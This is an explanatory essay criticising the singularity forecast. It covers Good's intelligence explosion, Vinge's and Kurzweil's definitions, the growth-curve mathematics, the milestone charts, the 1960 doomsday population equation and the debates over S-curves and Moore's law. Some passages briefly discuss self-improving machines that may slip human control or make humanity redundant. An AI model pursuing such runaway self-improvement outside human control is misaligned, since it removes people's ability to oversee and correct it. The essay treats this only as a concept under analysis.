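# Criticisms of the Technological Singularity as a Forecast of Irreversible Social Transformation

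## What the singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes so fast and so much that human life can never go back to what it was. The singularity forecast is the prediction that such a period is coming, usually within decades. Most versions rely on machines that design better machines. Proponents have predicted dates from the twentieth century to 2045 for the singularity or the machine that triggers it, and some technology executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had already begun. The people who developed the idea meant different things by it.

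### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician, a founder of game theory and computing. In a passage about von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science, Ulam recalls a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in the way people live. All this seemed to be leading, he writes, to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence of paraphrase, published after von Neumann's death, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines or give a date. It also leaves open which of the two men supplied the word.

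The idea of an ultraintelligent machine comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

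Good was also answering an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. His argument depends on this claim to get from human-level intelligence to intelligence far beyond it, and he offered it as a guess.

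Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its modern meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He listed four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which works only through trials on living creatures, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected that minds able to run such trials at much higher speeds would surpass us as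 we surpassed other animals.

Vinge knew Ulam's sentence and thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered the superhuman mind essential to the singularity; without it, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He wrote that at the singularity "our models must be discarded", and that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate honestly were already running into "an opaque wall across the future". He also acknowledged that if people failed to automate the design work behind ever better hardware, the performance curves would level off and the runaway would never start.

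The best-known definition comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He bases this forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology, like the biological evolution before it, progresses exponentially. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. He therefore counts the whole twentieth century as about twenty years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, and expects the twenty-first to bring on the order of 20,000 such years. His arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles smoothly every decade adds up to nearly 15,000 years' worth of progress over a century, but the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the rate will keep doubling.

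Kurzweil's versions of the older texts in this book differ slightly from the originals. He presents Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann as a direct quotation and reads it as saying that progress is exponential, although Ulam wrote only that it was "ever accelerating". He also quotes Good on the last invention but leaves out the proviso about control that immediately follows.

### Three meanings, and where they conflict

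By 2007 "singularity" was used for so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and an advocate of one version, sorted them into three schools of thought. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can date future inventions with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
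| Event horizon (a limit to prediction) | Minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; technology that improves intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

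Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That forecaster denies the event horizon, because he claims to foresee what superhuman minds will bring about. He also denies the strong form of the intelligence explosion, which holds that progress would no longer keep its old pace once the designers thought at the speed of transistors.

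Kurzweil writes that by the end of this century the non-biological part of our minds will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human brain. He expects people to live as long as they want, the distinction between human and machine to vanish, and intelligence then to spread from Earth through the universe. These predictions all go beyond the point where Vinge says our models fail. Kurzweil also once had trouble seeing that far ahead. He ended his first book, written in the 1980s, with machine intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence, and recalls that he found it hard to look beyond "so transforming an outcome". He later argued that humans' ability to model reality in their minds is enough to give them meaningful insights even into a civilisation far more intelligent than ours.

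The conflict is less serious than the table suggests, because Vinge does not keep to the strong claim either. A few pages after introducing the opaque wall, he guesses at what lies behind it: minds that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, and selves that can copy themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to fit a problem. The strong claim also goes too far. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's next move but can predict with some confidence who will win. Similarly, a limit to prediction might rule out the details of the future but leave some broad outlines. That would still be a problem for Kurzweil, who predicts much more than broad outlines.

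The conflict between the smooth curve and the intelligence explosion is harder to resolve. On the website of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that machines with access to their own design will improve themselves in "an increasingly rapid redesign cycle", which restates Good's argument. If the cycle speeds up progress, the curve should rise above the old trend when the cycle starts. One could reply that the trend already includes this effect, but then the curve's fit to past data is weak evidence for that claim, because humans did the designing in that period.

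Yudkowsky complained of writers who mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste", but a paper he co-wrote with Salamon and others seems to do the same. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* introduces Good's intelligence explosion and adds that later authors, including Vinge and Kurzweil, have called it the singularity.

Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the third meaning further, according to which parts of the loop machines would have to take over. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems achieve rapid and accelerating progress by improving AI software alone. In an AI-technology explosion, they must also improve chip design. In a full-stack explosion, they must improve chip production as well, which requires new factories and involves the longest delays. So evidence that software improvements alone cannot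 produce an explosion would not rule out a slower one through hardware.

### Three kinds of growth

"Accelerating" is imprecise because three different curves all speed up at first but later behave very differently. Let $x$ be the size of whatever is growing (e.g. computing power), $x_0$ its initial size, $t$ the time in years and $k$ a constant.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes:

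$$x = x_0 e^{kt}$$

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. In the simplest case it rises in proportion, so that $dx/dt = kx^2$, and the solution is

$$x = \frac{x_0}{1 - kx_0t}$$

Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling $K$, which gives an S-shaped curve:

$$x = \frac{K}{1 + (K/x_0 - 1)e^{-kt}}$$

Here are the three curves, each with $x_0 = 1$ and $k = 0.1$, which means growth of about 10 per cent a year at first. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

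| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 20 | 7.39 | no value | 6.95 |
| 50 | 148 | no value | 60 |
| 100 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

Only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes five years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The date at which they end is a mathematical singularity, a property of the formula. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the date implies only that the formula will have stopped describing the world by then.

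The exponential and logistic columns differ by about 2 per cent after ten years and 6 per cent after twenty, gaps that noisy data would easily hide. After a century, the exponential value is more than two hundred times the logistic one.

Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with the function $y = 1/x$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero. His own forecast, though, is exponential, or in places "double exponential", meaning that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, and both kinds of curve are finite at every date. He acknowledges that growth rates will be finite, but expects them to be so extreme that the change will look like a rupture in history to people without enhanced brains. His singularity is therefore a judgement about how fast is too fast for an ordinary person to follow.

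He also places the present near the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. However, an exponential curve has no knee, because the point where it appears to bend depends on how the axes are scaled, whether the plot covers ten years or a hundred. A date for the singularity therefore has to be based on something other than the curve's shape, such as a comparison between computers and brains.

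### The forecast as a chain

Put together, the singularity forecast makes five claims:

1. Technological change has accelerated.
2. The acceleration will continue.
3. Machines that improve themselves will drive it.
4. The result will transform society.
5. Nobody will be able to undo the transformation.

The first two are mainly Kurzweil's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he explains doubts about the second by pointing out that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so even sophisticated commentators project the current pace forward. This would explain why people underestimate an exponential trend if there is one, but it gives no reason to think that there is one or that it will last. Vinge expects progress to continue for a different reason. He argues that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids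 it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

The third claim is Good's, except that recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build more capable AI systems) may include human help for a time. The fourth and fifth extend the forecast beyond AI research, and the definitions tend to assume them. Kurzweil's, for example, includes the word "irreversibly".

An objection to one part of the forecast may not affect the others. Good's argument, for example, does not rely on any historical trend, so showing that the record of acceleration is an illusion does not weaken it. Similarly, someone who accepts an intelligence explosion can still doubt that it would remake society within a few years.

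The people who first made the forecast did not treat a good outcome as settled. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, which Stafforini quotes on his website, Good said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later, he notes that someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more to the world. Good suggests a million times as much for the machine, "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

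Vinge considered humanity's physical extinction possible and suspected that even the most benign singularity would not fit our ideas of good and evil. Kurzweil, by far the most optimistic of these forecasters, calls the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warns that it will also amplify our ability to act on our destructive inclinations.

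## Historical records of accelerating change

The evidence that technological change has accelerated consists of lists of important events and estimates of how many people have lived and how much they produced. Kurzweil relies mostly on the lists. Other writers used the population figures decades before him, and in 1960 three of them derived an exact date, 13 November 2026, from them.

### Kurzweil's milestone chart

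Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots events from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each point's horizontal position is the number of years since the event, and its height is the number of years from that event to the next one on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, with equal steps multiplying the value by ten, so billions of years and single decades fit on the same page. The points fall close to a straight line. According to Kurzweil, two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years passed between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

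If $T$ is the age of an event and $G$ is the gap before the next one, the line is roughly

$$G = cT$$

with $c$ at about one half. Life began a little under four billion years ago, and the next event took two billion years to arrive. The personal computer was about thirty years old when the book came out, and the next event took fourteen. So each milestone falls about halfway between the previous one and the present day.

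Kurzweil infers that the acceleration is continuous and that biological evolution leads directly into technology, as if they were one process. He says these charts show exponential growth in "order and complexity", although they plot only dates.

The curve is hyperbolic, not exponential. When the gap between milestones is proportional to the time left before a fixed date, their frequency is proportional to one over the time left, which gives a mathematical singularity at that date. Andrey Korotayev makes this point in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, where he fits such a curve to the milestones and gets a date of 2029. He doesn't expect a rupture that year and thinks the pace of change is more likely to start slowing around then.

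### Why the line ends at the present

Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with most of Kurzweil's book, noticed that its chart stopped about thirty years before publication. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the same thing would happen whenever anyone drew the chart. The horizontal axis measures time backwards from the person drawing it, so a straight line always brings the gaps down to nothing at that person's own date. If Benjamin Franklin had made the chart in 1800, Kelly writes, he would have found that the singularity was happening in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but any other inventor would do.)

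Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He replied that one may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and even then only after checking that the technology will not run into a limit. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it means the chart cannot support 2045 or any other date for the Singularity.

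Kurzweil also argued that the effect of exponential growth depends on the level it has reached. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 machines to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same doubling took it from 10 million to 20 million and changed the world. But nobody can tell from a list of past milestones which level of technology would be transformative.

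Kelly's claim is a little too strong. If the milestones really do converge on 2005, someone in 1800 who used the same list would see gaps equal to half the time left until 2005, so his line would flatten out at gaps of about a century instead of falling to zero. He could in principle tell that the convergence was still two hundred years away. To make the line reach zero in 1800, he would have to add events from the late eighteenth century that we no longer consider important. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested why he might well have done so.

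### Memory and the choice of events

Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) presents his own list of events converging on 2040. It starts with modern humans spreading from Africa about 41,000 years before that date, and each later entry halves the time remaining, from agriculture, writing and the ancient Greeks through to the personal computer. Schmidhuber cautioned readers against taking the list too seriously. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the convergence, so he had a motive to notice patterns that fitted and ignore the rest. The entries are also broad. The one for about 1400 includes the Mongol empire, Chinese voyages of exploration, guns, the Renaissance, printing and the Reformation, which together span more than two centuries.

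He illustrates how this can go wrong with a historian living in 1525, who might have listed Western printing (around 1444), the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, to twelve years, then six, then three, history would converge around 1540.

Schmidhuber proposes that people, and perhaps whole societies, give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length as they go further back. A history book written this way might have one chapter on the last 80 years, another on the 80 before that, a third on the previous 160 and a fourth on the previous 320. If each chapter contained three important events, a list of those events would look like Kurzweil's chart, even if important events had occurred at a constant rate.

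Memory is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Stone hand-axes changed very little over more than a million years, and nobody thinks the Palaeolithic had as many inventions per century as the twentieth century did. But memory could make a real acceleration look much steeper and more regular than it was.

Much of the early part of Kurzweil's chart consists of the taxonomic groups to which humans belong: mammals, primates, apes, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens*. In 2009 the biologist PZ Myers pointed out on his blog Pharyngula that the cow lineage has similar divisions, so cows would match humans for the first few billion years of the chart. A smaller group inside a larger one can't be older than the larger one, so the dates in such a list always move towards the present. A list running from mammals through even-toed ungulates and bovids to domestic cattle would follow the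 same pattern, but it wouldn't show that evolution was accelerating towards cattle.

The source notes for the chart, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite many papers on early rocks, fossils and tools that support the dates of the events, but Kurzweil acknowledges that he chose the events himself.

Kurzweil answers the charge of arbitrariness by plotting fifteen lists together, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about dates and about what to include, which scatters the points, but the trend remains. He also uses the work of the physicist Theodore Modis, who combined thirteen lists into 28 clusters of related events. The fifteen lists do show that Kurzweil didn't get his trend by picking events to suit himself. They are less independent than they look (two of them are Modis's), but the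 bigger problem is that averaging can't remove errors that all the lists share. All the compilers are human, so they might all give extra room to human ancestry. And as Schmidhuber notes, Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary, so they presumably share the same bias towards recent events. Histories written in different centuries would be a better test.

Modis himself raised the memory objection in 2012, prompted by someone who told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) argues that the objection does little to weaken his own analysis, because the most important milestones are likely to be remembered and the six since the Renaissance largely determine his results. He says that people are unlikely to have forgotten one of the most important milestones from so short a period. This is plausible, but his curve,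 which has three adjustable constants, then depends heavily on six points.

### Two attempts to count innovation

Modis draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. He defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the major milestones are equally important, so that

$$\Delta C = \frac{I}{\Delta T}$$

where $\Delta C$ is the added complexity, $I$ the shared importance and $\Delta T$ the gap in years. In his published forecasts $I$ works out at almost exactly 1. A milestone with a predicted complexity of 0.025, for instance, has a gap of 40 years after it. So his "complexity" is simply one divided by the gap, and when he says that complexity is about to decline, he is predicting that milestones will come further apart. He gets this result by fitting the rate of growth of a logistic curve, which must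 fall once it has passed its peak. Modis takes the curve's good fit so far as support for this choice, but a rising series that has only just reached its peak can't show how the other half will look.

In a 2021 article, Modis compared the two forecasts with actual events. He wrote that if the exponential trend had held, the previous twenty years should have brought five milestones comparable to the internet, DNA, the transistor or nuclear energy, but he found none. Someone else might have counted smartphones or gene editing, and his method has no rule for deciding whether they qualify.

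Modis expected the next milestone around 2033 and named AI as a candidate. In 2025 he decided that the milestone had already arrived in 2023. He now expects the following one around 2050 to 2052.

The advances of 2025 and 2026 challenge this forecast. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If Modis counted AI that does research as a new milestone, the gap after 2023 would be three years. The complexity for 2023 would then be one third, roughly ten times the value on his curve, which would seriously undermine the predicted decline. But he could also keep the count at one milestone, because his method merges events that lie close together. He already treats nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and the transistor as a single milestone. Very rapid progress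 could therefore be recorded as one event, at least until enough time has passed to separate its parts.

Even two milestones since the internet would be well short of the five that Modis says the exponential trend required by 2021. His count is therefore better evidence against a trend that steep than for a decline.

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took more than 7,000 innovations from a published chronology of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and by 2005 had fallen to about seven innovations per billion people per year, the same as in 1600. He also found that American patents per person had peaked in 1915.

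Dividing the number of innovations by population can hide growth in the total. In 1600 the world had roughly 550 million people, so a rate of seven innovations per billion people per year meant about four innovations a year. In 2005 it had 6.5 billion people, and the same rate meant about 45. The total is the better guide to how fast life changes, because an invention made in one place can spread everywhere. The rate per head gives some indication of how productive people are as inventors, but even for this purpose the denominator is odd, since much of the twentieth century's population growth took place in countries where few people had access to a laboratory.

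Huebner also counts every entry on his list equally, and the list's compilers may have missed recent work whose importance wasn't yet clear. Such omissions would bias the count in the opposite direction from Schmidhuber's memory effect. Patent counts are no more reliable, because they depend on the law and on how companies choose to protect their ideas, as well as on how much people invent.

### The doomsday equation

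Counts of people don't depend on anyone's opinion about what was important. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used them in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, a paper that *Science* published in 1960. They fitted a single curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

$$N = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population.

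For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The table compares the formula's results with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
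| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

World population stayed above the doomsday curve for more than thirty years after publication, before the curve rose rapidly past it. The change was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and by 1980 had fallen below the rate the formula required. A total can therefore appear to confirm a forecast for a decade or more after the process that produces the total has changed.

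World population reached 2 billion in about 1927, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. The first of these doublings took 47 years and the second took 48. On a hyperbolic curve, the second would have taken about 24 years.

The population curve stopped fitting the data because birth rates fell. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and about 2.3 by the early 2020s. They chose smaller families as people became richer, better educated and more urban, and as contraception spread. Food production per head rose over the same period, so population did not outrun its food supply, as people who worry about exponential growth usually expect. The link between having more resources and having more children, which had held for so long that it could be treated as a constant in the curve, broke down.

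### One curve or a few jumps

Michael Kremer, an economist, worked out a mechanism that would produce the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model has three parts. Output depends on technology $A$ and population $N$, with a fixed amount of land, so that $Y = AN^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1. Population rises until income per head is back at the subsistence level. And every person has the same chance of having a useful idea, which anyone can then use, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, $gN$. If income per head stays constant, population has to grow $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology:

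$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}N$$

In the model, a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which makes the growth hyperbolic. This pattern could end once income rises above subsistence and richer people have fewer children, because the growth rate would then no longer be proportional to population.

Kremer found that the growth rate of world population had risen roughly in proportion to the population's size over most of the period since one million BC. In a separate test that didn't depend on fitting a curve, he compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another around 10,000 BC: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. When Europeans reached the other regions, Eurasia and Africa had the most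 advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. However, five regions are a very small sample, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

The assumption that people are equally inventive everywhere also fits poorly with history. Inventions clustered in particular societies, such as ancient Greece, Song China and England during the Industrial Revolution, while other large populations produced few. Kremer could reply that such differences average out over thousands of years.

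In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a similar record of world output with a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In his later summary of the argument, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The first jump, to farming, made growth nearly 280 times faster, and the second, to industry, made it 60 times faster. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to somewhere between three weeks and three months.

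That last step extrapolates from two jumps, and Hanson himself writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. His account has no mathematical singularity. It also gives no reason to expect growth to speed up gradually before a jump, so steady growth today would be weak evidence for or against a coming jump.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) again fits a single curve, this time to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He let growth vary at random around the trend, which gives a range of possible futures instead of one date. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. His own checks show that the model also underestimates the speed of the Industrial Revolution and overestimates growth in recent decades. The first error is roughly what one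 would expect if growth sped up in steps, as Hanson proposed, and the second resembles the error in von Foerster's curve.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient data are too poor to show whether growth followed a hyperbola or came in a few separate jumps. Many of the early population figures are little better than guesses. Early output figures are even weaker, because economists largely construct them by multiplying those guesses by an assumed income near subsistence. Garfinkel also points out that the Industrial Revolution strongly influences the fit. A sudden jump in the last few centuries can make the whole record look like a smooth acceleration, even if growth before it showed no clear tendency to speed up.

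The published ranges support him. Estimates collected by the US Census Bureau run from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC and from 170 to 400 million for the year 1. These ranges imply average growth of anywhere from 0.03 to 0.06 per cent a year over those ten thousand years. With an average this uncertain, it is very hard to tell whether growth rose smoothly within the period or jumped when farming began. The better data don't support a smooth hyperbola either. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, little more than half the lowest of those estimates, and has the population doubling over the next thousand years, when most estimates show much slower growth.

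Growth has accelerated over the long run even if Garfinkel's objection is correct. It was far faster in 1900 than in 1500, and faster under farming than before it, whichever curve is fitted to the data. But the data can't support a forecast of when an explosion will happen. The hyperbola gives a date, but both population and output have grown more slowly than it requires since the 1970s. Someone who still expects an explosion has to argue that machines will take over the role people used to play in Kremer's loop, with extra output funding more artificial researchers instead of more children.

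## Whether exponential trends in computing and AI continue

Von Foerster's population curve failed because childbearing patterns changed. Newer singularity forecasts extend other trends, mainly in computing power and AI capabilities. Kurzweil accepts the common criticism that nothing in a finite world can grow exponentially forever, so the dispute is about when the growth will stop.

### The S-curve objection

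Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural process that looks exponential is really the early part of a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. The rate of logistic growth depends on how much has grown already and how much room is left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few of them, and slowly at the end because they have nearly run out of grass. Modis finds the same shape in epidemics, product sales and American oil production. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig are more cautious in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, writing that every other technology so far has followed an S-shaped curve, but that new technologies sometimes take over when old ones level off.

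The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doubts Kurzweil's timetable, says in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knows every apparent exponential is really an S-curve or some other curve. Kurzweil expects most trends to continue until they reach fundamental physical limits. Settling the question would require knowing the level at which a trend will flatten, and data from the early part of a curve are almost useless for estimating that.

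Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 0.5, doubling about every 1.4 units of time. One has no ceiling, and the other two follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| 11 | 245 | 239 | 197 |
| 14 | 1,097 | 988 | 523 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 957 |

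At time 8, after nearly six doublings, the three curves are within about 5 per cent of one another, so someone whose measurements were off by 10 per cent could fit an exponential to any of them. By time 14, the lowest curve is at less than half the value of the exponential, but the middle one is still only 10 per cent below it.

A good exponential fit therefore doesn't prove that a trend will continue, because a curve that is about to flatten can fit just as well. Being certain that a ceiling exists also doesn't mean it is near, since at time 8 both ceilings were equally certain and one was ten times as high as the other.

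The example also gives sceptics some support, because raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 delays the midpoint of the curve by only 4.6 units of time, or 3.3 doublings. If a trend doubles every four months, a ceiling a thousand times higher than expected postpones the slowdown by little more than three years.

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) tries to work out a trend's ceiling from the "knee" of its curve. An exponential has no real knee (Kurzweil conceded in his reply to Kelly that it "looks the same everywhere"), so Modis redefines the knee as the moment when a trend that still looks exponential begins to have serious effects on society. He thinks this must happen before the trend reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, because by then the exponential is 15 per cent above the logistic curve and people would notice the difference. He also thinks it can't happen before about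 10 per cent, because a trend that has achieved less than a tenth of its final growth can't matter much. He compares such a trend to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat. He concludes that any trend now near its knee can grow by a factor of only seven to ten, and says he can't think of one for which this would be worrying.

The 10 per cent limit assumes its conclusion. If nothing can matter until it has reached a tenth of its final level, then anything that matters today can grow at most tenfold, and no measurement is needed to show it. Computers clearly mattered in 1995, when Intel's Pentium Pro had 5.5 million transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion, nearly 17,000 times as many, although it includes a graphics processor and the Pentium Pro did not.

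The same chip exceeds the ceiling that Modis fitted to Moore's law. His 2012 chart of transistors per microprocessor levels off below 10 billion in the late 2020s. He also expected internet use to level off at 72 per cent of people in the United States, not much above 67 per cent in the European Union, and 33 per cent in the rest of the world. Growth would then be slow for perhaps a decade before another wave. By 2024 about two thirds of the world's population was online, including more than nine in ten Americans.

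Modis knows that an S-curve's ceiling is unreliable when estimated from early data. He and a colleague, Alain Debecker, put the error at up to 75 per cent either way, but his own work suggests it can be much larger. When he fits an S-curve to world population since 1900, it levels off below 10 billion. When he fits one to the last two thousand years, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, which the population would reach around 2700. (He describes the second curve as 23 per cent complete, but six billion people would be about a third of one per cent of that ceiling.) Both curves fit their data well, and a 75 per cent error is far too small to explain the difference between their ceilings.

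### Replacing one technology with another

Kurzweil's main reply is that each technology follows its own S-curve, but a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plots the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, which used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

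He also answers the comparison with rabbits, which run out of food and space. He argues that an evolutionary process draws on "relatively unbounded" resources because each stage supplies better tools for the next, as when engineers use computers to design computers. Matter and energy do limit computation, but he estimates that nobody will come close to that limit this century.

Kurzweil gives a small model of this process. Let $V$ be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

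$$V = c_1W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2V$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives ordinary exponential growth. To get the acceleration in his chart, he has to add spending on computers, $N$, which grows exponentially at a rate $g$. Knowledge then grows in proportion to $NV$, and if $k$ combines the constants,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k e^{gt}W, \qquad W = W_0 \exp\left(\frac{k}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)\right)$$

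Kurzweil's model gives a double exponential, but even in this model, growth is faster than exponential only as long as spending on computers keeps rising. The solution printed in his essay is slightly wrong, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.

Modis accepts that a new S-curve can begin where an old one ends, but says that periods of slow growth separate the two. He adds that these smaller curves are part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

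Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. In a speech to chip engineers, published by Intel as *Keynote Transcript* (Moore, 2003), he showed that the performance of Intel's processors, a separate measure from component count, had doubled about every 20 months since 1971. He said that he saw no sign of a slowdown, but one began within about two years.

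Moore had mentioned the cause in the same speech. The power that a chip uses is roughly

$$P = CV^2f$$

where $C$ is the electrical capacitance that the chip has to charge and discharge, $V$ is now the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed, the number of steps per second. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, engineers could raise the clock speed without melting the chip as long as they kept lowering the voltage. They had gone from 12 volts to 5 and then below 3. But a transistor needs some minimum voltage to work reliably, and very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Moore suspected that the limit would be around one volt.

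Intel's fastest Pentium ran at 100 megahertz in early 1994 and its fastest Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a 38-fold increase in ten years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6.2 gigahertz. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) compared Intel processors with similar heat output across several years and found that performance had still not returned to its old trend.

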